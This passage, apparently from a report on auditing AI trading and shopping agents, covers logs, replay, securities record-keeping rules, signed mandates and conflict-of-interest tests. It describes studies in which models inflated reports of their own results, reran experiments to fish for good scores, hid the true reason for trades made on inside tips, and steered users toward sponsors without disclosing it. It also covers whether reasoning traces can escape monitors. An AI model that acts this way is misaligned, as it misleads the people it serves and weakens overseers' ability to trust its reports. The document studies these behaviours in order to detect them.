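The list of rejected options matters most when past prices aren't publicly recorded. A reviewer can reconstruct the bids for a share from market data months later, but an online shop's price from last Tuesday may be gone. If Riedl and Desai's shopping agent had recorded the $425 offer it turned down, its user could have seen the $25 overpayment. But an agent could pad the list with bad offers to make its choice look good, so the reviewer should sometimes search independently.

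The records also have to be linked to one another. If the seller raises the minimum price at noon, a reviewer needs to know which orders the agent sent before it received the change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for the full chain from source data to action and effect. It calls for an entry for every handoff between agents, which would help when one agent plans a sale and another places the orders.

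### Detecting changes to a log

An operator facing a lawsuit has a reason to edit its log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by giving each entry a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry's data and the previous entry's hash.

A toy formula shows the idea, though real systems use functions such as SHA-256. To compute an entry's fingerprint, the formula multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the time and the price in cents, divides the total by 997 and keeps the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

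1. At 11:00 the agent sees a bid of $50.05. The sum is 0 + 1,100 + 5,005 = 6,105, which leaves a remainder of 123.
2. At 11:01 it sells at $49.98. The sum is 31 × 123 + 1,101 + 4,998 = 9,912, which leaves 939.
3. At 11:30 it sells again at $49.95. The sum is 31 × 939 + 1,130 + 4,995 = 35,234, which leaves 339.

Suppose the operator later changes the bid in the first entry to $49.98, to hide the better offer. The three fingerprints become 116, 722 and 591. Anyone who kept the original 339 can tell that the log has changed.

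Someone outside the operator's control has to keep that number. Otherwise the operator can edit an entry and recalculate the chain so that it still looks consistent. The toy formula is also easy to cheat, because many different entries give the same remainder. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it, or that the agent recorded everything. If the agent never logged the $50.05 bid, the chain would preserve an incomplete record. It is therefore better for separate software, such as the program that passes the agent's requests to the market, to write the log. The agent then can't leave out a request it made through that program.

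### What a replay needs

To rerun a decision, the operator must have recorded the exact model version, the instructions, the settings that control randomness and every answer the agent received from its tools. The model's name isn't enough, because a developer may update a model without renaming it, and an agent could run on two versions on the same day. If only the developer can run a version and later retires it, the operator can't replay the decision.

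Replaying the 11:00 decision is also more informative than replaying the whole day, because over a whole day the rerun agent may place different orders, and the recorded prices won't reflect them. Reviewers need many replays to find rare mistakes. If an agent makes an error in one run out of 200, a reviewer who reruns the decision 100 times has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it.

### What agency law and the SEC require

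American agency law has long required agents to keep accounts. Under Section 8.12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an agent must keep accounts of money and other property it receives or pays out for the principal, and provide them to the principal. For the share sale, the accounts would cover the proceeds and any fees. The section doesn't require the agent to record its reasons for a sale or the offers it rejected, and the parties can agree to weaken the duty. Software can't owe a duty, so a court would also have to find a person or company that does.

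Brokers have much more detailed obligations under SEC Rule 17a-3. For each customer order, a broker must record the terms, the account, the times it received and entered the order, and the price if the order trades. It must make this record even if the order never trades.

Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep order records for at least three years, and some core accounts for six. A broker that stores records electronically can use a format that prevents rewriting or erasure. Since a 2022 amendment, it can instead keep an audit trail of every change and deletion, from which it can recreate the original. That gives brokers' records some of the protection that a hash chain provides.

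If a customer's AI agent split the sale into sixty orders, these rules would produce a good record of each order but no record of the plan, because the broker may never have seen it. When a customer enters an order electronically, the broker only has to note that fact, so its record need not show whether a person or a program made the decision. A company that supplies an agent has no duties under either rule unless it is a broker or dealer.

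Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms* reports that the SEC's new agenda includes possible changes to brokers' record-keeping requirements.

### FINRA's guidance on AI records

FINRA's 2026 guidance comes closer to what a reviewer of an AI agent would need. *GenAI* tells firms that monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version they used and when, and having people check the outputs. These are suggestions, and each firm must still work out what FINRA's existing rules mean for its AI records.

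FINRA also warns, in a section on agents, that "complicated, multi-step agent reasoning tasks can make outcomes difficult to trace or explain". It advises firms to consider how they will track agents' actions and decisions, what data agents can access and where a person should be involved. In its separate post on agents, FINRA adds that they may lack the transparency and predictability assumed in traditional supervision.

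FINRA's advice to track an agent's actions is easier to follow than its advice to track decisions. A firm can log every order by routing it through one program, but FINRA doesn't explain what would count as a record of a decision. A firm could store the model's reasoning trace, the options presented to it or a short explanation it wrote afterwards, and a reviewer could reach a different conclusion about the same sale from each.

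### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws can require a longer period.

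None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force a few days earlier postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives recruitment and credit scoring as examples. The date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and vehicles, is 2 August 2028.

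Annex III does not list selling shares or shopping, so most of the agents discussed here would probably fall outside these rules even after 2027, though an agent that screened job applicants for an employer would be covered. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also fairly short. An applicant who learned a year later that the agent had treated her unfairly might find that both companies had lawfully deleted them.

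### The consolidated audit trail

US regulators also keep a database, the consolidated audit trail (CAT), that tracks orders for shares and options across the whole stock market from the moment a broker receives them. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement Rule 613* (2023), the systems it replaced made it impractical to follow an order that brokers split, combined or sent between markets. Those systems also didn't identify the customer, or even show that two orders came from the same customer.

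Better Markets (2026) defends the database with the example of Lawrence Billimek, who worked for a large asset manager. The SEC charged him with telling an associate, Alan Williams, about the firm's trades before they happened, so Williams could trade first. The scheme made at least $47 million. An outcome review of any single order might have missed the scheme, because each loss would have looked like an ordinary price movement.

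But the database cost nearly $250 million a year, according to SEC chairman Paul Atkins in May 2025 (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC to Review Trade Data Collection*, 2025). The exchanges and FINRA run it jointly, and the industry pays. In an August letter to the committee in charge, Atkins said he had told staff to draft a rule that would make firms report to the SEC or its designee instead (Atkins, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). He expected the transition to last until late 2027.

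The SEC proposed that rule on 20 November. Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost* that Congress would fund the system and that brokers would report substantially the same information as now. Atkins said this would make the database "accountable in its governance and disciplined in its costs". The comment period ends on 25 January 2027.

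The proposal also covers clocks. If an agent's clock is a second slow, a bid that vanished before the agent sold could appear to have still been available. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards and store the synchronization logs for at least three years. A customer's own agent would not have to do either, so a reviewer should trust the broker's times over the agent's.

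Even a perfect audit trail starts when the order reaches a broker, so it wouldn't show why the agent picked the worst hour of the day to trade. It could show that sixty orders came from one account, and a regulator could use it to spot a strange pattern across thousands of accounts.

### Signed purchase mandates

Payment companies have reason to record what happens before an order, because if a customer says "I never agreed to that", someone has to decide who pays. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025 with more than 60 other organisations, addresses such disputes with digitally signed mandates. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that others can check.

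The original version of the protocol has two main ways of buying. When the customer is present, the agent assembles a basket and the customer signs a "cart mandate" that fixes the items and the price. When the customer wants the agent to buy something later, they sign an "intent mandate" with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent may buy only within those conditions. A separate "payment mandate" shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

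These documents are good evidence of an agent's authority. If a customer signed an authorization to buy a laptop for up to $500 and the agent paid $620, the breach is obvious, and nobody has to reconstruct what the customer told the agent. A similar document for the share sale could state the number of shares, the deadline and the $49 minimum, which would make it much easier to apply strict liability to breaches of authority.

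Signed mandates are much weaker evidence of loyalty or skill. Riedl and Desai's agent could have bought the $450 item under a valid $500 mandate, and the signature would have made the purchase look even more legitimate. A signature also can't show that the customer understood the conditions. In an intent mandate, the agent may turn a loose request into precise terms, and a customer in a hurry may sign them even if they are wrong.

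### Whether reasoning traces give the real reasons

A reasoning trace seems to address these problems by showing what the agent was thinking. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested how often traces mention something that changed a model's answer. Models were given multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. The test then focused on cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.

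Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but a reviewer can still apply the method to any agent that can be replayed.

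Suppose the seller's agent can see that Venue A pays its developer, and a reviewer replays one decision 1,000 times with that information and 1,000 times without it. In this invented example, the agent picks Venue A in 700 runs when it knows about the payment and in 400 when it doesn't, so the payment accounts for roughly 300 choices. If only 50 of the traces mention the payment, at least 250 of those choices have a trace that omits what changed the decision, and the reviewer could not have learned this from any single trace.

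Traces may be more reliable when the task is hard. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs to reach its answer from reasoning that only rationalises it. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down. But if it has to work through several steps to do something harmful, it usually has to write some of them out, and a monitor can read them. The models tested could learn to evade a monitor, but only with substantial help.

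This distinction does not help detect small conflicts of interest. An agent can favor one venue over another with almost no reasoning, so its trace could easily omit the real cause. A plan to spread a large hidden sale across several accounts would take more reasoning and would be more likely to show up in the trace.

Researchers testing 2026 models have found frank admissions of misconduct in the models' traces, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. An admission of misconduct in a trace is therefore strong evidence against an agent, while a clean trace is only weak evidence in its favour. Training on the traces could make clean ones even weaker evidence.

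Some developers show customers only a summary of the trace, and another model may have written that summary. The principal then can't check what it omitted.

### Agents' reports on their own work

Most principals will read the short report that an agent writes when it finishes, rather than the trace. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives a good reason to be careful with these reports. The authors' organisation, Epoch AI, asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen.

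After an adjustment for speed, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's technique did not improve performance at all. But both models reported inflated results. When they got stuck, they reran almost identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them.

The traces were much more revealing than the reports. In the traces, both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores, and Fable described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Much of what the models wrote in their reports was literally true, but Fable's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

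Owen and Bye don't know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In each case, a principal needs the work checked.

An agent that trades has many opportunities to use the same trick. Suppose it tests a useless selling method 20 times, and the results vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 basis points. On average, the best of the 20 results will look about 9 basis points better than the method's true result, or $450 on a $500,000 sale. If the agent reports only that test, it gives an accurate figure but the false impression that the method works. A reviewer who checked the action log would find the other 19 tests.

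The Epoch study covers one research task and a few models, so it can't show how often agents exaggerate after ordinary purchases. It does suggest that reviewers should take the numbers from the log and use the agent's report to decide where to look. Robinhood's activity feed makes this partly possible, since it lists trades separately from anything the agent writes about them.

### Volume, privacy and records written for reviewers

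Full records quickly become too long to read. Suppose the seller's agent makes a decision every minute of a trading day and writes 500 words of reasoning each time. That is 390 decisions and 195,000 words, which would take about 13 hours to read. A reviewer who picks 20 decisions at random has a 5% chance of including the worst one. Choosing the decisions with the most unusual prices would work better, though it would miss careless ones that happened to turn out well. An AI reviewer could read everything, but somebody would have to check its work.

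The records can also harm the people they are meant to protect. The seller's mandate might mention a divorce or a house purchase. A live log would reveal how many shares the agent still had to sell, the kind of information Billimek passed to Williams. FINRA warns that agents working with sensitive data may store, disclose or misuse it by accident. A complete prompt log would keep a second copy of whatever the agent saw.

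This concern is also part of the dispute over the consolidated audit trail. Randall reports that Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, welcomed the November proposal and said the database had long been "a honeypot of sensitive investor information". Earlier in 2026, the SEC had ended the reporting of personally identifiable information to the database. That makes a leak less damaging, but a regulator who finds a suspicious pattern may need an extra step to learn who was behind it.

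Operators can reduce the conflict by giving different people different records. The principal might see everything about their own sale, while an outside body holds only the hash, which reveals almost nothing about the contents but can be used later to prove that they haven't changed. An operator could also delete the reasons for the sale after a few months and keep the orders for years. However, a court may need the deleted reasons to decide whether the agent served the seller's interests.

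Records written for a reviewer are harder to use as evidence. When a human broker writes a two-page explanation of a trade, the effort is at least weak evidence that the broker thought about it. An AI agent can produce two pages for a fraction of a cent, whether the decision was good or bad. If a rule requires agents to explain why they rejected three alternatives, they will produce three plausible explanations every time, and the reviewer will learn very little from them.

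A record written before the outcome is harder to tailor to it. An operator could require the agent to state its plan, its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and then file a hash of that statement with the broker before the first order. If the agent says at 9:30 a.m. that it will pause when the spread doubles, but keeps selling through a doubled spread at 2 p.m., it can't later claim to have planned that. The statement might still be a poor guide to why the model acts, but a reviewer could at least compare it with what the agent did.

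## Whether compliance can hide other aims

An agent can keep complete records and still serve someone other than its principal if its procedure leaves it some choice, as nearly every procedure does. FINRA's rule requires a broker to compare markets but doesn't specify which one to use, and an order to sell 10,000 shares by the close can be carried out on thousands of schedules. Misaligned optimization, the steady pursuit of an aim that differs from the principal's, can occur entirely through choices the procedure permits. An agent's "aim" here means whatever its choices consistently favour, without implying that software wants anything.

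### Choosing among permitted actions

Suppose a procedure permits a set of actions *P*. Each action *a* is worth *U*(*a*) to the principal and *W*(*a*) to somebody else, such as the firm that operates the agent. A loyal agent picks the permitted action with the highest *U*. An agent with another aim picks the one with the highest *W*, which we can call *b*. The principal's loss is the gap between the best permitted action and the chosen one:

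loss = max *U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*), where the maximum covers every *a* in *P*

A reviewer who checks only whether *b* belongs to *P* will approve it every time.

In this invented example, an agent may use any venue whose expected cost is within a set tolerance of the cheapest:

| Venue | Cost to the client | Payment to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 basis points | None |
| B | 6 basis points | 0.5 basis points |
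| C | 8 basis points | 2 basis points |
| D | 12 basis points | 5 basis points |

With a tolerance of 1 basis point, an agent that serves the operator picks B, and the client loses 1 basis point. A tolerance of 3 lets it pick C, and a tolerance of 7 lets it pick D. A looser procedure therefore allows a larger loss but doesn't always cause one, because the venue that pays the operator most may also be the cheapest for the client.

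Suppose the tolerance is 3 basis points and the agent sends 10,000 orders of $5,000 each to Venue C. Every order complies, but each costs its client an extra $1.50, or $15,000 in all, and the operator collects $10,000.

A single client has almost no chance of noticing. If costs vary between orders with a standard deviation of 50 basis points, the average over 100 orders has a standard error of 5 basis points, which is larger than the gap. The usual statistical test would flag the client's results about 9% of the time, compared with 5% without steering. Over all 10,000 orders, the standard error falls to 0.5 basis points, one-sixth of the gap. A reviewer who can get the pooled data from the operator and knows what the orders should have cost would then find chance a very implausible explanation.

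### Robinhood's committee and router

The SEC's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial, LLC* (2020), an order that settled charges against the broker, describes a real conflict of this kind. In 2016 Robinhood negotiated with the trading firms that would fill its customers' orders. These firms could split the same money between better prices for customers and payments to the broker. At least one firm told Robinhood that large retail brokers typically left customers 80% and took 20% as payment for order flow. Robinhood negotiated roughly the reverse and, according to the SEC, explicitly offered to accept less price improvement for its customers in return for higher payments.

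At about the same time, Robinhood set up a Best Execution Committee, which met at least monthly and included the company's general counsel. In 2017 it built a smart order router that sent each order to the trading firm that had provided the most price improvement in that stock over the previous 30 days. Someone who examined only the router would have seen a sensible method that prioritized getting customers better prices.

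However, the router chose only among firms that had agreed to Robinhood's payment rates. When one of them said in mid-2017 that it would start paying less, Robinhood stopped sending it orders. The conflict of interest had shaped the router's options, and the router then looked for the best price among them. A reviewer therefore has to ask who drew up the list of options as well as how the agent chose from it.

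The committee could see that customers were getting little price improvement. The SEC found that the committee took no steps to learn whether the payments were the cause, and didn't compare Robinhood's results with other brokers' until October 2018. A fuller internal analysis in March 2019 showed that Robinhood was well behind its rivals "no matter how we cut the data". On orders of more than 500 shares, the average customer lost over $15 in price improvement compared with those rivals.

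The SEC put the total loss at $34.1 million between October 2016 and June 2019, after allowing for the roughly $5 commissions other brokers charged. Robinhood agreed to pay a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2020). The penalty also covered misleading statements to customers, including a website claim that Robinhood's execution quality matched or beat that of other major brokers.

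### Bad procedure without proven harm

On 22 December 2023, Interactive Brokers agreed to pay FINRA $3.5 million over its best-execution reviews, according to InvestmentNews' *'This LPL case is a grab bag,' says industry attorney* (2024). InnReg's *Broker-Dealer Fined for Inadequate Execution Quality Reviews and Supervisory Failures* summarises the findings. From 2014 to 2023, the reviews were ad hoc and poorly documented, and they did not regularly assess competing venues. The firm's written procedures did not specify which statistics to examine or when to change order routing.

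According to FinanceFeeds' *FINRA fines Interactive Brokers $3.5m for best execution violations*, FINRA also found that the firm adjusted where it sent some orders so it could earn volume-based rebates, without reasonably assessing how this conflict of interest affected customers. Interactive Brokers neither admitted nor denied the findings. It told InvestmentNews that FINRA had not found that its router harmed customers, and that it had left the router's logic unchanged after its own testing.

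The lack of such a finding is weak evidence that customers lost nothing, because the complaint was that the firm had not measured their results properly. The two accounts at the firm got the worst prices in an experiment that Schwarz and colleagues ran during those years. That doesn't prove harm either, because customers differ between brokers.

FINRA treated the Interactive Brokers case as a failure of procedure, whether or not anyone lost money. The SEC found both a failure of procedure and a loss at Robinhood. The agent that uses Venue C follows its procedure and still causes a loss. Enforcement records will contain few such cases because regulators usually have no grounds to charge a firm that complied, so the records are little evidence of how often these cases happen. The nearest evidence is probably Huang and colleagues' finding that several brokers kept sending orders to their more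 expensive trading firms, though the study could not establish why.

### Symbolic compliance

Robinhood's committee resembles what the sociologist Lauren Edelman called symbolic compliance. Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination but were vague about how to comply. Many employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Some of these protected workers, but others mainly demonstrated respect for the law and did little to change whom employers hired or promoted.

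Edelman also argued that judges gradually came to accept such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Employers thus helped define the standard that courts applied to them. This can happen even when the managers who set up a grievance office sincerely believe in it.

Best execution has the same problem. FINRA's *Customer Order Handling* lists committees that meet at least quarterly among its effective practices, and Robinhood's committee met monthly. But FINRA also says such committees should carry out the reviews and decide whether to change where orders go, which Robinhood's did not do adequately. The same page reports that some firms still fail to compare their results with those available in competing markets, or use routing logic that isn't based on execution quality.

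An AI agent could comply symbolically with almost no effort, for example by collecting three required quotations and then buying from its operator's partner anyway. Courts that accepted the quotations as proof of diligence would make the mistake Edelman described.

### Assistants that favour a sponsor

A company can give an AI agent a conflict of interest with a sentence of instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The deployer's instructions encouraged the model to favour sponsoring airlines but left the decision to the model. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

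Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, and the models often brought up a sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights' features, so a reviewer who only checked facts would have passed these answers. But on average the models failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of the cases where they brought up the alternative.

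People do follow such advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026, not the Liu who wrote the negotiation test) reports that participants chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time when an AI assistant tried to persuade them and 22.4% of the time with an ordinary search engine. Most participants did not notice the steering.

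It is less clear whether they were worse off. Li (2026) points out in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* that the experiments also measured how much people valued their choice, by letting them keep the book or take $1, and found no significant decline. A loss of this kind could be hard to detect by asking customers whether they are satisfied.

### Steering through the question

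Li's experiment shows that an agent can steer a customer before comparing any products. In one example, headphones A are better on one quality, headphones B are more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. If the sponsor makes B, the assistant can ask, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A customer who cares most about A's strength will still truthfully answer "comfort" if comfort matters more to them than battery life. A separate program, which isn't given the sponsor's identity, then recommends B.

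Li ran 40 simulated cases of this kind, with a fixed set of preferences for each customer. After neutral questions, a language model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. When the questioner was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's, the figure rose to 70%. An AI judge examined 20 of the cases with slanted questions and found every recommendation consistent with the customer's answer. In five of those 20 cases, the customer had clearly received the worse product.

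The same judge did notice, when asked about it separately, that all 20 questions had left out an important trade-off. A reviewer can therefore catch this kind of steering by examining the whole conversation. A milder instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit but told the assistant to remain helpful, changed none of the choices. Li's results show that slanted questions can work, but not that shopping assistants ask them without being told to.

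### Aims from the deployer and aims from training

In these experiments the deployer supplied the conflicting aim, but training affected how the models responded to it. Given the same instructions, one model recommended the expensive flight 28% of the time and another 83%. Wu and colleagues also varied the airline's commission between 1% and 20% and found that many models barely reacted to its size, which suggests they were following a hint rather than trying to maximise the company's income.

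When instructed to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight at rates that often exceeded 90%. Someone who read only those instructions would have concluded that the models were loyal to the customer.

An agent may also favour someone without being told to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut spending on a project. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some runs the company was on course to miss that target by $30,000, and the cut would close the gap. The models were told to be objective, and only the person or body they reported to changed.

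When the chief executive's bonus was at risk, models that reported to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with an extra 4.3% for models that reported to an outside auditor. The difference only just reaches a lenient threshold for statistical significance, so it is fairly weak evidence of favouritism. A follow-up with four models, all reporting to the chief executive, is more convincing. The recommended cut rose by 12.2% of the budget when the bonus was the chief executive's and by 4.2% when it was a colleague's. In three of the original eight models, the chief executive's bonus had no significant effect.

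Either recommendation was permissible in these cases, since cutting a doubtful project can be good business. In one run, the model's reasoning trace included a calculation that the cut would secure the bonus and a statement that the bonus should not be the main reason for the decision. In its explanation to the chief executive, it recommended the cut and gave only business reasons, such as the departure of the lead chemist. So and Imas caution that comparing the two texts can't establish why they differ.

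Here the deployer supplied the reporting line, but the tendency to favour a supervisor must have come mostly from training. Models may also favour themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to favour options aligned with their own identity, and that trying to correct this lowered the rate only slightly, to 64.9%. A shopping agent with this bias might prefer its maker's products even if nobody asked it to.

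The principal loses the same amount wherever the aim came from, but the source matters to anyone who has to find the cause or stop the behaviour. An investigator can look for a deployer's aim in the agent's instructions, contracts and payments. An aim acquired in training appears in none of these, and neither the deployer nor the developer may know about it. One way to tell the two apart is to remove the instruction or payment and see whether the agent still favours the same party.

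### Insider trading with a false explanation

In a 2023 experiment, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulated firm. The model was under pressure to perform and received an inside tip about a company. It traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason, though nobody had told it to lie. Buying those shares was not forbidden in itself, so a reviewer needed to know the true reason to recognise the breach.

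Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues at the Bank of Italy, who wrote *Chat Bankman-Fried*, initially failed to reproduce the trading part of the result. They later found that many models would set aside basic financial rules, though o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, was more resistant than the others. They did not test whether the models lied about doing so.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested both the trade and the explanation with seven open-weight models, which anyone can download. They compared single agents with teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, one planned and one decided. They also varied the kind of pressure and the instructions, which ranged from ethical to ruthless.

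| | Traded on the tip | Traded, hid the reason and kept hiding it when questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 35.4% of runs | 31.0% of runs |
| Teams | 68.2% of runs | 62.2% of runs |

Once they had traded, single agents kept up the false account about 88% of the time and teams about 91% (the second column divided by the first). The teams were more deceptive overall mainly because they traded more often. In one run, a manager asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had known about a merger in advance. The model reasoned privately that it needed a deceptive reply, then attributed the trade to its algorithms and market trends.

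In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) doubts that such results reveal an aim of the model's own. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, without any preference for lying. Rates near 90% rule out fair coins, but Shkolnikov argues that a program using biased coins would be no more deceitful. A better test is whether the model favours a false statement more when the falsehood brings an advantage. For example, one could compare how readily it denies a trade it made with how readily it admits to one it didn't make.

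He also notes that the prompt supplied the role of investment manager and its objective, so the original experiment can't show that the deception began with the model. This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as proof of an aim acquired in training. A firm that deploys such an agent still has reason for concern, because real trading firms also assign roles, set targets and apply pressure, and the firm would receive a false explanation whatever its cause.

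### Comparing pooled results

Pooled data expose the agent that uses Venue C, whatever the source of its aim, but they work less well if the agent steers only some customers. Suppose it adds 10 basis points to the cost of only 1,000 of the 10,000 orders. The average over all orders rises by 1 basis point, or two standard errors, which a reviewer could easily dismiss. Among the 1,000 affected orders, the gap is more than six standard errors. A reviewer might find it by separating the results by customers' wealth, which Wu and colleagues' results suggest is a sensible place to start.

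Pooling prices also doesn't detect a bias that most agents share because they run on the same models. It doesn't detect an aim that leaves the price unchanged either, such as collecting customers' data for the developer.

### Randomised and paired tests

A reviewer can assign some orders at random, so that the agent can't reserve the easy ones for its partner. If the reviewer randomly sends half of the 10,000 orders to Venue A and half to Venue C, the 3-basis-point gap is three standard errors wide, which is still clearly detectable. The reviewer then doesn't need to know in advance what an order should cost.

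To test recommendations, a reviewer can change only the motive and keep the customer and product the same. Liu's travel test did roughly this. A simulated traveller considered the same package twice, once after a sales message from a model that knew about the commission and once after a plain description. With one model as the traveller, the sales message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points across 143 pairs. Liu had picked cases in which the traveller's decision was close, so the figure would be lower for ordinary bookings. Some of the effect may have come from livelier writing rather than the commission, because the plain description contained no sales language.

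Travel companies already run randomised tests, but usually to see which version sells more. A message that pushes people into a poor choice can raise sales as much as one that helps them find a better trip, so whoever designs the test has to measure what the customer gained.

Such tests detect only the motives that someone thought to vary. In Li's experiment, a reviewer who replayed the final recommendation with and without a sponsor would have found no difference, because the program making the recommendation had no information about the sponsor. The reviewer would have had to vary the question instead. An aim acquired in training is even harder to detect, because the reviewer has no copy of the model without it. They can hide a brand name and see whether the choice changes, but only if they already suspect the model favors that brand.

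The measurements can also fail. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the flight experiment with 12 models. Their first attempt gave a sponsored rate of 4.7%, because the AI judge had run out of space for its answer and recorded every case as unclear. After they fixed this and switched to the original study's judge, the average for the ten open-weight models was 46.9%. An operator that wanted a low rate would have had little reason to look for the error.

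### Removing the conflict

If the operator of the 10,000 orders could not take payments from venues, it would have no reason to prefer Venue C. The EU has banned such payments, known as payment for order flow. The SEC let Robinhood keep receiving them but had a consultant check that the firm's policies required it to regularly compare its payments and execution quality with those of other brokers.

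Schwarz and colleagues' experiment showed that removing the payment doesn't guarantee a good price. A ban on outside payments also leaves an operator free to favour its own products, and it doesn't affect a bias acquired in training. The models in So and Imas's study had no stake in the bonus. Telling the models about the conflict in general terms did not eliminate the effect, although some other changes to the instructions helped.

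### Narrowing the agent's discretion

A tighter procedure limits the damage from any aim, including one that nobody has discovered. If the tolerance falls from 3 basis points to 1, the most the agent can cost its clients over 10,000 orders falls from $15,000 to $5,000.

The tight rule also takes options away from a loyal agent. Suppose such an agent sometimes uses a venue with a worse quoted price because large orders do better there, and this gains clients an average of 1 basis point. The tight rule would forbid this. If *q* is the probability that the agent serves the operator, the expected cost to clients is 3*q* − (1 − *q*) basis points under the loose rule and *q* basis points under the tight rule, so the tight rule is better when *q* is above one third. A client with good reason to trust the agent should therefore give it more freedom, and the other remedies can help to justify that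 trust.

Shoppers can limit an assistant's discretion by asking for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. In Maier and colleagues' experiment, the assistants could recommend a sponsored flight that cost twice as much as the alternative. When users asked for the table, which put the prices side by side, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero for two OpenAI models.

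The table helps because the sponsored flight was plainly worse than another option on the list. It would not show an option the assistant left out, and it can't help much when the whole category is harmful. In a separate test, a user described serious money problems to an assistant whose sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. The two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96% of theirs. A neutral table of payday lenders would help that user find the cheapest loan, but the better advice might be not to take one.

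## What happens when the standard becomes the training signal

Comparison tables and tight procedures restrain an agent that already exists. A developer can also apply a standard during training by rewarding the model for meeting it. This may improve the agent, but it makes the standard less reliable as a test of that agent.

### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents, has a model attempt a task many times and makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Outcome supervision scores only the final result, while process supervision scores each step.

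Suppose a trading agent's job has three steps: it proposes a benchmark price, writes a selling plan and carries out the sale. If the steps earn rewards *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and *r*<sub>3</sub>, ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and all the later ones:

- credit for step 1 = *r*<sub>1</sub> + *r*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>3</sub>
- credit for step 2 = *r*<sub>2</sub> + *r*<sub>3</sub>
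- credit for step 3 = *r*<sub>3</sub>

Under outcome supervision, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are zero and *r*<sub>3</sub> is the score for the final price, so all three steps get the same credit. In this invented example, the finance chief resigns during a careful sale, and a careless sale happens to meet a large buyer:

| Run | Score for the price | Ratings of the three steps | Credit from the outcome | Credit from the ratings |
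|---|---|---|---|---|
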